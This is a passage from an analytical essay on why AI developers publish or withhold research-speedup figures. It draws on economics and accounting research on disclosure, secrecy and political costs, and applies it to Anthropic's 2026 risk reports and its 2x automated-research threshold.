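Even a firm that wants a patent may publish part of its research. Baker and Mezzetti (2005), in *Disclosure as a Strategy in the Patent Race*, point out that publishing raises the standard an invention must meet to be patented and so prolongs the race. They calculate that one in six of the patents IBM received from 1996 to 2001 cited IBM's own earlier disclosures, a figure Gill cites.

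Defensive publication doesn't explain why a developer would publish a speedup. To show that an invention isn't new, a publication must describe every element of it in enough detail for a skilled person to use it. A statement that agents complete 46% of some class of tasks doesn't describe an invention. A developer publishing defensively would release methods without figures, which is the reverse of what Anthropic and OpenAI have done in their speedup reports.

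Patents may also poorly protect the methods that speed up research. Anton and Yao (2004), in *Little patents and big secrets*, note that it is hard to detect when a competitor infringes a patent on an internal process. A developer could copy a rival's way of running experiments without outsiders noticing.

### Revealing part of a secret to signal the rest

Anton and Yao mainly study a firm that has found a cheaper way to make its product and must decide how much of the technique to reveal. The firm can't reveal more than it knows, and whatever it reveals helps its competitor. The competitor also uses the amount revealed to infer how much the firm knows in total. Anton and Yao suggest that Ford may have disclosed a great deal about its moving assembly line partly to show competitors how low its costs were.

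In one model, firms patent and fully disclose small advances but keep large ones mostly secret when legal protection is weak. Secrecy can hurt the leading firm, however, because a competitor that doesn't know how far behind it is may stay in a market it would otherwise leave.

An AI developer could use this strategy by publishing one useful technique to suggest that it has better ones. The signal is credible because the developer gives up an advantage by sharing the technique. A speedup figure alone gives away little, so it can't signal strength in the same way, and readers need another reason to believe it.

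### Keeping a lead hidden

The risk of disclosure discussed so far is that rivals learn a method. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) shows that a leader may want to hide even the fact that it has one. In the paper's model, two firms race to develop a product, and each can use an existing technology or first look for a faster one.

Suppose the product takes 4.5 years on average with the existing technology. Finding the faster technology takes two years on average, and finishing the product with it takes one more. At any moment, the chance that a step is about to finish doesn't depend on how long it has already taken. One firm has just found the faster technology. If its rival knew, the rival would stop looking and build with the existing technology, which would give it an 18% chance of finishing first, compared with about 17% if it kept looking. The leader therefore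 does slightly better if the rival doesn't know and keeps looking. On a $10 billion prize, the secret is worth about $150 million to the leader.

Kim and Poggi found that firms conceal their discoveries when the prize is large and when the law lets a firm keep using a technology that someone else later patents. Their model suggests that an AI developer with an unexpectedly good system for automating research might withhold its research speedup as well as the system's design, since a sudden jump in the reported speedup could make rivals change their plans. The motive to conceal is weaker for ordinary coding agents, which all the leading developers already use.

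Fear that a rival will patent first can also hasten disclosure. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2016), in *Patent Rights and Innovation Disclosure*, model firms whose secret inventions become more valuable as they work on them. Each firm would like to wait, but patents early in case another patents first. Hopenhayn and Squintani fitted the model to American seed breeding in the late 1980s and estimated that the best research time for society was 43% longer than the time firms took.

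Publishing a research speedup doesn't protect a developer from pre-emption, because it gives the developer no exclusive right to anything. Releasing a model is a better defence, since it wins customers before a rival can. A release also lets outsiders test the model and see how fast the developer is improving. Competition may therefore reveal a speedup by prompting earlier releases, even if the developer never publishes a figure.

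### Whether AI rivals would quit

The quit-or-continue example assumes that the loser gets nothing. In practice, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell models at the same time, and second place can be worth a lot. If the loser in the example earned $1.25 billion, a rival with a 20% chance of winning would break even by staying in. If the loser earned more than that, the rival would stay in even after seeing the leader's figure. When even the firm with the worst result can profit by finishing, Gill's model predicts that nobody quits and that the leader discloses nothing.

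Money already spent also makes a rival less likely to quit, because it leaves less to pay. The $3 billion in the example is only the remaining cost. A developer that has already built its data centres and hired its researchers may find it worth continuing even with a fairly small chance of leading.

When rivals can imitate quickly, a leader loses more by revealing its methods. According to *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026), which discusses frontier AI as an example, once a leading solution is visible, others can adopt it and test refinements. But fast imitation also makes the headline figure less discouraging to a rival. If the rival expects to copy much of the leader's advantage within months, the news might lower its estimated chance of winning from 40% to only 32%, and it would stay in the race.

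A rival that has hired several of the leader's researchers may already have a good idea of the speedup, which gives the leader less reason either to publish it to deter the rival or to keep it secret. Staff movement matters less when only a few people know the method.

The most serious problem for the deterrence theory is that rivals may respond to disclosure by investing more. Suppose the rival in the example learns that its chance is only 20%, but can raise it to 45% by spending another $1 billion. It then expects a profit of $0.5 billion, which is better than quitting. The leader's expected profit falls to $2.5 billion, half what it would have been if the leader had said nothing. Gill cites a 2004 model by Gordon in which firms keep intermediate results secret for this reason, even though rivals would gain no technical knowledge from them.

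AI developers seem to behave more like this than like firms about to quit. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who increasingly believe they can't safely slow the race on their own and want governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint. Developers that feel unable to slow down are unlikely to drop out if a competitor reports a 2x speedup.

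In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo writes that he used to think announcing milestones would make rivals race harder, but now expects them to race about as hard as they can regardless. If he is right, publishing a speedup would have little effect on rivals' effort in either direction.

An agreement to slow down would make silence about speedups more suspicious than it is now. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that each keep to a safe pace until they see signs that the other has sped up, and then race. A firm that breaks the agreement benefits until its rival finds out, so it has a strong reason to hide its speedup.

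### Figures without methods

The race models predict that a developer hoping to discourage rivals will publish its speedup but withhold the methods behind it. The figure will discourage rivals only if they believe it. Gill points out that how much a disclosure helps a rival depends partly on how much detail the leader must release to be credible. If the leader in the quit-or-continue example could prove its speedup only by revealing the method worth 15 points, it would do better to stay silent.

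An outside evaluator such as METR can solve this problem by vouching for the figure without revealing the methods behind it.

Publishing figures without methods is poor evidence that a developer is trying to deter rivals, because ordinary proprietary costs predict the same pattern. A developer trying to deter rivals would also stress its lead and publish before they committed money to their next models. OpenAI instead reported the tasks at which its agents usually fail, and argued that all labs should have to publish such indicators. Its November report makes more sense as a message to officials and the public than as a warning to Google. Deterrence is more plausible against a smaller developer that has not yet raised the money for its first frontier model, because such a developer has less to lose by quitting.

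## Weighing the evidence from other industries

Companies in other industries disclose less when rivals could use the information, but the strongest evidence concerns narrow facts such as customers' names. For broader disclosures, such as profit forecasts, studies disagree about whether the threat from rivals reduces disclosure or increases it. Fear of rivals is therefore a credible reason for an AI developer to withhold the causes of its research speedup, but companies in other industries have probably also used it as an excuse to hide bad news.

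### Why competition is hard to measure

Outsiders cannot observe what a disclosure would cost a firm, so researchers long used the structure of the firm's industry as a substitute. A common measure was concentration, the extent to which a few firms make most of the sales, and researchers took high concentration as a sign of weak competition. *Trade Secrets Law and Corporate Disclosure* (Li, Lin and Zhang, 2018) draws on *Challenges and opportunities in disclosure research* (Berger, 2011) to explain why the results were inconclusive.

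Concentration can rise because competition has become fiercer. If five American firms share a market equally and foreign firms drive three of them out, the two survivors each make half of the American firms' sales instead of a fifth, so the industry looks less competitive. *Product market competition shocks, firm performance and CEO turnover* gives such an example. Some data sets also leave out private firms. Li and colleagues note that many earlier results no longer held when Ali, Klasa and Yeung (2009) included them. A measure that covered only listed American companies would have missed most Chinese developers, as well as Anthropic and OpenAI while they were private.

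*The impacts of product market competition on the quantity and quality* (2010), by a different Li, found that firms disclose more when they face potential entrants and less when they face existing rivals. One possible reason is that bad news about a market, such as high costs, may keep entrants out, while existing rivals are already there and can use what they learn. OpenAI's figure of $2,400 a day for its median researcher's agents might discourage a start-up, but it gives Google no reason to leave the market. The association between competition and disclosure was weaker for industry leaders, so it offers little guidance on the few companies at the frontier.

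### Laws that protect trade secrets

Li and colleagues studied a change in the law instead of using measures of industry structure. Since the 1970s, courts in some American states have adopted the inevitable disclosure doctrine, which lets a company stop an employee from joining a rival if the new job would inevitably lead the employee to reveal its trade secrets. Because courts acted at different times, the researchers could compare firms in states that had adopted the doctrine with firms in states that had not. Their sample had over 28,000 firm-years (a firm-year is one firm observed for one year) between 1994 and 2010, according to *Deciding How Much To Disclose* (Tan, 2019). After courts adopted the doctrine, firms disclosed less about who their customers were.

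Firms become more secretive when the law protects their secrets better, because a rival that can't hire people who know the secrets has more to gain from reading public reports. Suppose a customer's name would let a rival take $10 million of business, and the rival has a 70% chance of learning it anyway by hiring a salesperson. Publishing the name then costs the firm $3 million on average. If legal protection cuts that chance to 20%, the average cost rises to $8 million.

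Whether a firm names its customers is a good test because the firm knows the names and rivals have more use for them than investors do. The design still has weaknesses, because other laws may have changed in the same states at about the same time, and a firm that can keep its staff may change in ways unrelated to rivals reading its reports.

The mechanism works in the other direction for AI developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are based in California, whose courts have rejected the inevitable disclosure doctrine and whose law bars most non-compete agreements. Rivals can already learn widely shared knowledge by hiring their staff, so these companies lose less by publishing it.

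The effect on customers' names was stronger in volatile industries and where new firms threatened to enter, and weaker among firms that depended more on outside finance. Frontier AI is volatile, but its developers also depend heavily on outside finance, so these results suggest opposite predictions for them. The finding on entrants seems to conflict with the 2010 paper, in which the threat of entry was associated with more disclosure. The most likely explanation is the type of information disclosed. An entrant can contact a named customer immediately, but a forecast of poor profits may persuade it to stay away.

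Glaeser (2018) studied what firms publish instead of their secrets. He used annual reports and later lawsuits to measure how much firms relied on trade secrecy. He also used the dates when states passed the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that strengthened protection. Firms that began to rely more on secrecy disclosed less proprietary information and more of everything else, but became less transparent overall.

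This is close to what AI developers have done. Anthropic published the share of its code that Claude wrote and the share of work that Claude leads, but removed the estimates of algorithmic progress from METR's report. A reader who judged openness by the number of figures published would have thought Anthropic was becoming more open. However, separating proprietary information from the rest is harder in AI than in most industries, because outsiders don't know which research statistics a competitor could use.

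Later work on the inevitable disclosure doctrine found a similar substitution. In *The Effect of Trade Secrets Law on Stock Price Synchronicity*, Kim, Su and colleagues (2020) report that firms disclosed less about customers and products but increased some other voluntary disclosure. *The effect of trade secrets protection on disclosure of forward‐looking financial information* found that managers forecast earnings more often and further ahead, especially at firms with intensive research and nearby rivals. But Callen, Fang and Zhang found in *Protection of proprietary information and financial reporting opacity* that firms' financial reports as a whole became more opaque.

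### Tariff cuts and profit forecasts

Cuts in import tariffs expose domestic firms to more foreign competition, and governments usually make them for reasons unrelated to how much those firms disclose. In *Product Market Competition and Managerial Disclosure of Earnings Forecasts*, Huang, Jennings and Yu (2017) compared how forecasting changed at American firms affected by large tariff cuts with how it changed at other firms over the same years. Suppose the share of firms that forecast their annual earnings falls from 50% to 40% in the affected industries and from 50% to 47% elsewhere. The estimated effect of the tariff cut is then the extra fall of 7 percentage points. Huang and colleagues found a statistically significant decrease in annual forecasts.

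The tariff study addresses the problem of measuring competition, but it may not isolate the effect of fear of rivals. Li and colleagues, citing Lang and Sul (2014), question what competitive advantage a firm gives up by forecasting its earnings shortly before it announces them. Firms might also forecast less because foreign competition makes profits harder to predict, or because fewer people ask for forecasts. *Financial analyst coverage for U.S. firms facing foreign competition*, which covers manufacturing from 1984 to 2005, found that fewer analysts followed American firms after large tariff cuts.

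Competition seems to affect voluntary reports on other subjects too. *Product Market Competition and Voluntary Corporate Social Responsibility Disclosures* (Ryou, Tsang and Wang) found that companies published fewer and shorter social responsibility reports after tariff cuts.

| Change in law or trade | Disclosure that fell | Disclosure that rose |
|---|---|---|
| Courts adopted the inevitable disclosure doctrine | Customers' identities (Li and colleagues), customer and product information (Kim and colleagues) | Earnings forecasts (*The effect of trade secrets protection on disclosure of forward‐looking financial information*) |
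| States passed trade-secret statutes | Proprietary information (Glaeser) | Other information (Glaeser) |
| The United States cut import tariffs | Annual earnings forecasts (Huang and colleagues), social responsibility reports (Ryou and colleagues) | |

The evidence on earnings forecasts points in both directions. Both results can be right, because tariff cuts bring in new competitors, while the doctrine makes it harder for existing ones to hire away a firm's secrets. A firm whose secrets are safer may worry less that an optimistic forecast will prompt rivals to look for them. A research speedup is more like an earnings forecast than a customer's name, because it summarises how well the company is doing without revealing how, and the evidence is weakest for that kind of disclosure.

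Firms can also change what they say without saying less. Chu, Huang and colleagues (2025) used software to identify the topics in the management discussion section of American companies' annual reports. After large tariff cuts, firms moved away from the topics that others in their industry discussed. AI developers' reports are similarly hard to compare, but that may simply be because the companies have different data and no agreed standard to follow.

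Firms can also disclose information vaguely. *Industry Peer Competition and Management Earnings Forecasts* found that firms facing more competition were less likely to forecast a single number instead of a range, particularly if they led in sales or did research and development. Anthropic gave a similar range when it said its research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. But any honest estimate of a research speedup has a wide margin of error, so a range is weaker evidence of concealment here than it would be in a forecast of next quarter's earnings.

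### What redaction costs a firm that sells shares

American companies must file their important contracts with the SEC, but they can redact some commercially sensitive terms. Verrecchia and Weber (2006), in *Redacted Disclosure*, found that when firms redacted, trading in their shares became thinner and dealers received more compensation for the risk of trading with someone better informed. This compensation is part of the gap between the prices at which dealers buy and sell a share. Firms in competitive industries redacted more often, as the theory predicts, but so did loss-making firms. Firms issuing long-term debt redacted less, which suggests that secrecy is more costly for firms that need money.

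The cost of withholding information is easiest to see when a company first sells shares to the public. Boone (2016), in *Redacting Proprietary Information at the Initial Public Offering*, describes a study with Floros and Johnson of 2,199 offerings from 1996 to 2011. About 40% of the companies redacted at least one contract. The average first-day rise in share price was about 21%, and shares of companies that redacted rose about seven percentage points more than those of comparable companies. A first-day rise means the company could have sold its shares for more. On a $10 billion offering, an extra seven points gives the new shareholders $700 million that the company could have raised, so redaction pays only if keeping the information from rivals is worth more than that.

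Redacting apparently was worthwhile for many of these companies. Over the following three years, the companies that redacted were more profitable and grew faster than others in their industries. They also tended to raise more of their money later, once investors had seen results, and their insiders sold shares more slowly. Boone reads the slow selling as a sign that the redactions protected an advantage rather than hid bad news. Investors in an AI developer that has just gone public could also watch how quickly its insiders sell.

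The seven points may overstate the cost of redaction itself. Companies that redacted were younger and spent more on research, which makes them harder to value anyway, and statistical controls can't remove every such difference. The figure also comes from redacted contract terms, such as prices and deadlines, at companies mostly unfamiliar to investors. A frontier developer is famous and many analysts study it, so a missing contract price might matter less. Withholding the causes of its research speedup could matter far more, because much of its valuation may depend on how fast its models will improve.

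Fame also limits how far a newer study applies to AI. In *Creating visibility*, Dambra, Schonberger and Wasley (2024) found that private firms planning a share offering commonly issue press releases and attend conferences before they file a prospectus. The study builds on Merton's idea that investors buy only shares they know about. Anthropic and OpenAI don't need a research speedup figure to get noticed, though they may want one to support a high share price.

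### Whether firms use rivals as an excuse

A company that says it withholds its divisions' profits to protect itself from rivals may be hiding poor results from its shareholders. Suppose it has two divisions of equal size and reports an overall profit margin of 20%. If it reveals that one division earns 10%, readers can work out that the other earns 30%. It therefore has to withhold both figures whether it wants to hide the strong division from rivals or the weak one from shareholders. This argument, which Li and colleagues take from Leuz (2004), explains why readers can infer so little about a company's motive from its silence about divisions.

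The same arithmetic may explain some of Anthropic's redactions. METR's public report gives the overall pace of progress. If it also gave the contribution of computing power, readers could estimate how much came from better algorithms and data. Anthropic might remove a harmless item because readers could use it to infer a sensitive one.

*Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?* gives more direct evidence that some firms' reasons for secrecy are excuses. It uses short selling, which profits investors when a share price falls, and treats levels above what other factors would predict as a sign that managers had private bad news. This excess short selling was associated with less buying by insiders and with accounts that the company later had to correct downwards. Firms with more of it asked to redact more often in the following quarter, even after the study controlled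 for competition. The result is suggestive but not conclusive, because short sellers may dislike the same uncertain projects that a firm has good reason to keep secret.

Thompson, Urcan and Yoon found in *Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?* that share prices absorbed news more slowly and insiders traded more after a firm filed a redacted contract. Companies redacted more often after a 2019 rule change reduced the SEC's oversight, as one would expect if SEC review had kept some firms from redacting information they wanted to hide. The difficulty, as SMU's *Redacted* (2023) points out, is that information that would hurt a firm if rivals saw it is likely to matter to investors too.

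A reader should lower their opinion of a firm that redacts, but usually not by much. Suppose half of all firms have bad news, and that 50% of firms with bad news redact, compared with 40% of firms without it. A redaction then raises the chance of bad news from 50% to about 56%. A report from an independent reviewer who has seen the redacted material, as METR had at Anthropic, can be more informative than the redaction.

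Executives say they limit voluntary disclosure partly because of rivals, but more of them cite the risk of setting a precedent. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2004), in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed 20 more. Almost 70% of those who answered wanted to avoid setting a precedent that would be hard to maintain. About 59% agreed that limiting disclosure helps to avoid giving away company secrets or harming their competitive position, and 46% wanted to avoid lawsuits over forecasts that turned out wrong. Survey answers can't show what firms actually do, and executives may overstate their concern about rivals because it is a more respectable reason for secrecy than poor results.

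The worry about setting a precedent probably applies to AI developers too. Once a developer publishes its research speedup every quarter, readers will notice if it stops. A single figure in a model's system card creates less of an obligation to keep reporting. A developer that knows its speedup, can prove it and has little to fear from rivals might therefore still prefer not to start reporting it regularly.

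### How far the results apply to a few AI developers

All of these studies estimate averages over hundreds or thousands of firms. Only a handful of developers work at the AI frontier, so a similar regression isn't possible, and one executive's views can outweigh an average effect. Leuz and Wysocki (2015), in *The Economics of Disclosure and Financial Reporting Regulation*, also found that causal evidence on disclosure rules was still relatively rare, even for ordinary companies.

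The mixed results also damage the theory less than they seem to. In the model by Verrecchia, Kim and Taylor, the pressure to disclose and the cost of disclosing can rise together, so a study that measures only one may find no effect when both are high. Both are probably high for AI developers, so a weak average effect in other industries is no reason to think that AI developers ignore their rivals.

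Akamah found in *Strategic Non-disclosure of Major Customer Identity* that firms were more likely to withhold customers' names in industries with many private companies. Private companies can read a listed rival's filings without publishing similar ones. The first AI developer to list its shares would face the same imbalance until the others followed, so it might put less detail in its voluntary reports even as its compulsory ones grew longer.

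Studies of predation, in which a strong firm tries to drive out a weak one, apply less well to AI developers. *Discussion of "Is the risk of product market predation"* examines Bernard's evidence that this risk affects disclosure, and considers what it means for regulating small private firms. A rival that learns how little cash such a firm has may start a price war that the firm can't survive. Anthropic and OpenAI can raise billions of dollars, so the fear of being driven out gives them less reason to hide a weakness.

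There is also evidence that openness helps innovation overall. *Does Transparency Stifle or Facilitate Innovation?* compared countries and examined reforms that made securities markets more transparent. Research spending and patenting were significantly higher where outsiders had more information about firms. If better access to finance is the reason, the benefit would be smaller for frontier developers, which have had little trouble raising money. A national average could also hide losses at the firms with the most valuable secrets.

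The closest parallel to Anthropic's redactions is probably a rule change in South Korea. Until 2003, the country's regulator required listed companies to break down their costs into materials, labour and overheads. It made the breakdown optional in 2004, on the grounds that it contained proprietary information. According to Chicago Booth's *What Prevents Us from Saying ‘Sorry’?*, Berger and his co-authors found that companies had used one another's breakdowns to keep up with competitors, and that not having to publish them helped firms protect cost innovations. A developer's split of progress between computing power, data and algorithms is a similar breakdown, so the Korean evidence supports withholding that split much more than it supports withholding the speedup.

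## Checking for a reason to report a low figure

Regulators, politicians and the public also read developers' reports, and reporting a high research speedup may lead to investigations, new obligations or protests. Accounting researchers call these political costs. Watts and Zimmerman (1978), in *Towards a Positive Theory of the Determination of Accounting Standards*, argued that firms exposed to political costs prefer accounting methods that lower their reported profits, because politicians are more likely to single out a firm that looks very profitable. By the same argument, a developer that fears regulators would prefer to report a low speedup.

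Watts and Zimmerman's evidence came from lobbying over a 1970s proposal by American standard-setters that companies adjust their accounts for inflation. The change would have lowered some companies' reported profits and raised others'. Among companies whose profits would have fallen, the larger ones were more likely to support the proposal. They had expected this, since large firms attract the most political attention. But large firms differ from small ones in many other ways, so later researchers looked for firms that came under political pressure at a known time.

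### Profits under political pressure

Managers can change reported profit without changing cash flow, because profit includes estimates, such as how many customers will never pay. Accruals are the difference between profit and the cash a firm's operations bring in. Jones (1991), in *Earnings Management During Import Relief Investigations*, predicted each firm's accruals from its change in revenue and its plant and equipment, using data from the firm's earlier years. She treated the difference between actual and predicted accruals as discretionary, meaning chosen by managers. Suppose a steelmaker's accruals are predicted to lower its profit by $40 million this year, but they lower it by $70 million. The extra $30 million counts as discretionary.

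Jones studied 23 firms in five industries that stood to gain protection from imports. The US International Trade Commission considers profits when it decides whether imports have injured an industry, so these firms had a reason to report low profits. Their discretionary accruals lowered reported profits during the investigations. *The Effect of Antitrust Investigations on Discretionary Accruals* (Cahan, 1992) found the same pattern at 48 firms that US authorities investigated for monopoly offences between 1970 and 1983.

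Struggling firms also have honest reasons to write down their assets, which weakens Jones's result. That objection applies less to the oil companies studied in *Political Costs and Earnings Management of Oil Companies During the 1990 Persian Gulf Crisis* (Han and Wang, 1998). The price of crude oil roughly doubled within months of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, and President George H. W. Bush publicly asked oil companies to show restraint. Companies that expected to profit from the crisis used accruals to report smaller gains.

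All three studies infer the managers' choices from what a statistical model fails to explain, so none is conclusive. But their results point in the same direction for firms that wanted government help, firms under investigation and firms making unpopular profits. No accounting standard or auditor limits which models, dates and baseline a developer uses to measure a research speedup, so developers have more room for choice than firms reporting profit, and could get a low figure without falsifying anything.

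### Unraveling before a regulator

If a regulator is the only reader, unraveling starts with the lowest speedups instead of the highest. Suppose the five developers with speedups of 1.0x, 1.5x, 2.0x, 2.5x and 3.0x each now want the lowest possible estimate. If the regulator put a silent developer at the average of 2.0x, the developers at 1.0x and 1.5x would publish to prove that their speedups were lower. The regulator would then put a silent developer at 2.5x, so the one at 2.0x would publish too. That would raise the estimate to 2.75x, and the one at 2.5x would publish. Only the developer at 3.0x would stay silent, and the regulator would correctly infer its speedup.

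When developers want to report a low figure, those with high speedups can stay silent because outsiders can't tell whether they have measured their speedup. If speedups are spread evenly between 1x and 3x and 75% of developers have measured theirs, those who measured less than about 2.33x publish and those who measured more stay silent. An investor who assumed that developers want to report high figures would instead suspect that a silent developer's speedup was below 1.67x.

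A regulator should also read vague statements differently when developers prefer to report low figures. Grossman's buyer took "at least six apples" to mean exactly six. By the same logic, a regulator should take "less than 2x" to mean just under 2x, because a developer at 1.5x would have said "less than 1.6x". This inference holds only if the regulator worries more with every increase in the speedup. If duties simply begin at 2x, a developer at 1.2x has no reason to be more precise than "less than 2x", so the statement could mean anything from 1x to just under 2x.

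### Figures just short of a line

When a threshold has consequences, researchers look for bunching, an unusually large number of firms just on the favourable side of it. Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings Management to Avoid Earnings Decreases and Losses*, found fewer American companies with small losses, and more with small profits, than a smooth distribution would contain. If a smooth distribution would put 100 firms just below zero and 100 just above, but the actual counts are 60 and 140, then 40 firms appear to have turned a small loss into a small profit. Burgstahler and Dichev estimated that 30% to 44% of firms with small losses turned them into profits, and that 8% to 12% of firms with small falls in profit turned them into rises.

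Other accountants doubt that manipulation causes the gap. In *Earnings Management? The Shapes of the Frequency Distributions of Earnings Metrics Are Not Evidence Ipso Facto*, Durtschi and Easton (2005) argued that researchers create much of it when they divide profits by share prices and leave out firms with missing data. In *An Alternative Interpretation of the Discontinuity in Earnings Distributions*, Beaver, McNichols and Nelson (2007) traced part of it to taxes, which shrink profits towards zero but shrink losses less. Burgstahler and Chuk (2015) replied in *Do Scaling and Selection Explain Earnings Discontinuities?* that the gap still appears when researchers use better methods.

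Gilliam, Heflin and Paterson's *Evidence that the Zero-Earnings Discontinuity Has Disappeared* (2015) found that the gap at zero vanished after the United States tightened its accounting laws in 2002. This is easier to explain if manipulation caused at least some of the gap, since the new laws did not change how researchers scale profits.

There are too few AI developers to look for a gap in the distribution of reported speedups. A single figure just below 2x is weak evidence of underreporting, because a rising speedup has to pass through that range. If it rose by 0.1x a month, it would spend a month between 1.9x and 2x. Repeated reports of 1.9x would be more suspicious if other signs of progress were accelerating.

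### Anthropic's 2x threshold

The closest AI case to these accounting studies is Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The company's safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, contains an early warning threshold for automated research. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the threshold is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of progress doubles, so that one year brings what would take two at the baseline rate.

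A doubled pace meets the threshold only if automated research plausibly explains a substantial part of it and further acceleration looks likely if the trend continues. Anthropic compares its progress both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. A doubling that Anthropic expects but has not yet observed also counts.

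Anthropic writes this test, applies it and can change it, whereas companies under political pressure do not usually write the accounting rules they report under. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated research among the policy changes since the previous report. An update can make a test stricter or looser.

#### The public and private versions

Anthropic published the report, which covers February to July, on 14 August. It kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low". According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it did so with noticeably less conviction because its best tests had become too easy for the models. Anthropic said publicly that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of progress "by less than a factor of 2."

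The private version, which METR read, was less reassuring. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below 2x, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97x, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

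METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But it concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall and that those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

So "less than a factor of 2" was true of Anthropic's central estimate, but the estimate was only slightly below 2. A reader who assumed the highest figure consistent with the wording would have been almost exactly right. Fear of rivals only partly explains the omission.

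#### Innocent explanations

The doubt was real, as most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking the July models had not crossed the threshold, according to Zinner. Anthropic was fairly confident that the acceleration in 2025 had causes other than AI, though it believed AI was key to sustaining the faster trend. Those other causes matter under the policy. Even METR's later central estimates for October put AI's recent contribution alone at less than a doubling.

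The benchmark trend can also be read in more than one way. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. According to the podcast host Rodriguez, Ord gets an acceleration of only 1.4x after allowing for that jump. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the benchmark scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had not redacted.

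This kind of uncertainty is a good reason to be cautious about claiming a doubling, but it also makes "less than 2x" a poor summary. Suppose an estimate of 1.95x has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.3x. The chance that the true figure exceeds 2x is then about 43%. If Anthropic had good reason to think its estimate was 0.1x too high, the chance would still be about 31%. An early warning threshold is meant to catch chances of that size, and Anthropic evidently thought the possibility worth stating in private.

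Anthropic's invitation to METR is stronger evidence of good faith. ETV Bharat reports that McCandlish, who is responsible for the scaling policy, said the company began the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. METR's staff started work at Anthropic on 12 August, two days before the risk report came out. Anthropic therefore had good reason to expect, when it published the milder wording, that an outsider would compare it with the private version. It then let METR publish the unfavourable comparison, although it had the right to redact any non-public information. The oil companies in Han and Wang's study had no comparable reviewer.

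The rest of the August report also did not look like an attempt to avoid attention. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", and disclosed that a filter meant to block dangerous chemical and biological requests had an unnoticed gap for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi wrote that he had not expected the company to reveal so many of its mistakes when it did not have to.

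The direction of the errors still needs explaining. The political cost hypothesis predicts errors that favour the firm, whereas honest confusion should produce some errors each way. In Anthropic's February report, the staff survey and its follow-up favoured the conclusion that the model had not reached the threshold, as did the wording in August. If each error had been equally likely to go in either direction, both would have favoured that conclusion one time in four, so this is weak evidence. It is consistent with people hoping the model was below the threshold and choosing their words accordingly. A plan to mislead regulators is much less likely, given what Anthropic showed METR.

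#### Anthropic says it has met the threshold

On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amendment to the prospectus for its share offering that it had determined that it met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The first amendment, filed eight days before this one, had said only that the company expected it "may imminently meet" the threshold, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Between the two filings, on 5 November, McCandlish had promised an analysis that would cover where Anthropic stood against its policy.

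| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Public risk report | Acceleration of less than 2x |
| August | Private risk report | Just below 2x, and plausibly above it |
| 26 October | Prospectus | It might recognise a significant acceleration only afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It may imminently meet the threshold, and has in the past recognised an acceleration only afterwards |
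| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It has met the threshold, because of expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

The last two entries are compatible because the system card assesses one model and the amendment assesses the company's direction. In the amendment, Anthropic also removed a statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page as of 12 November. Anthropic wrote in the filing that further reports would follow, but it did not name the future models or give a speedup or an expected date. The material that Anthropic had kept out of METR's public assessment included forecasts for future models, so outsiders cannot check the basis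 of the decision.

A company determined to stay below the threshold could have kept waiting for observed results, which lag behind the research that produces them. Anthropic instead used the part of its definition that allows for expectations, nine days before its shares began trading. This counts against the idea that it was simply avoiding the threshold. It does not rule out that political costs gave Anthropic a reason to report a low figure in August, because progress had continued since then, METR had published its findings, and a prospectus carries legal risks that a safety report may not.

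Meeting the threshold also places limited demands on Anthropic. The policy calls for "eyes on everything", meaning that the company records critical AI development work and uses AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people and models. It also calls for ambitious security research, systematic tests of whether models are aligned, and progress reports that outsiders review. These are the company's own plans, with no outside party to enforce them, and none of them obliges it to stop training models. The public reaction was probably a greater deterrent to admitting a doubling. Rodriguez called METR's findings possibly the scariest AI report she had ever seen.

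### Why a developer would also publish high figures

The main objection to the political cost explanation is that Anthropic often draws political attention to itself. In September, a month after the risk report, it announced that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development. According to Business Today, it also reported that about 30,000 agents were working at once on its most-used internal platform, and that safety work received only around 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one week of July. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for a federal law that would make frontier developers test their models and publish summaries of the results. OpenAI also wants all labs to be required to publish indicators of research automation.

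Part of the answer is that no threshold in the policy depends on the share of work that Claude leads, so reporting a high figure for it had no consequences. A threshold does depend on the speedup, which was reported as "less than a factor of 2". The political cost hypothesis therefore predicts more caution about the speedup than about activity measures. That fits August and September, but not November, when Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

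A developer could ask for regulation and still want to avoid political costs. The large companies in Watts and Zimmerman's study lobbied for a rule that would have made them look less profitable. A developer that expects regulation anyway may prefer to help write it.

#### Sincere concern

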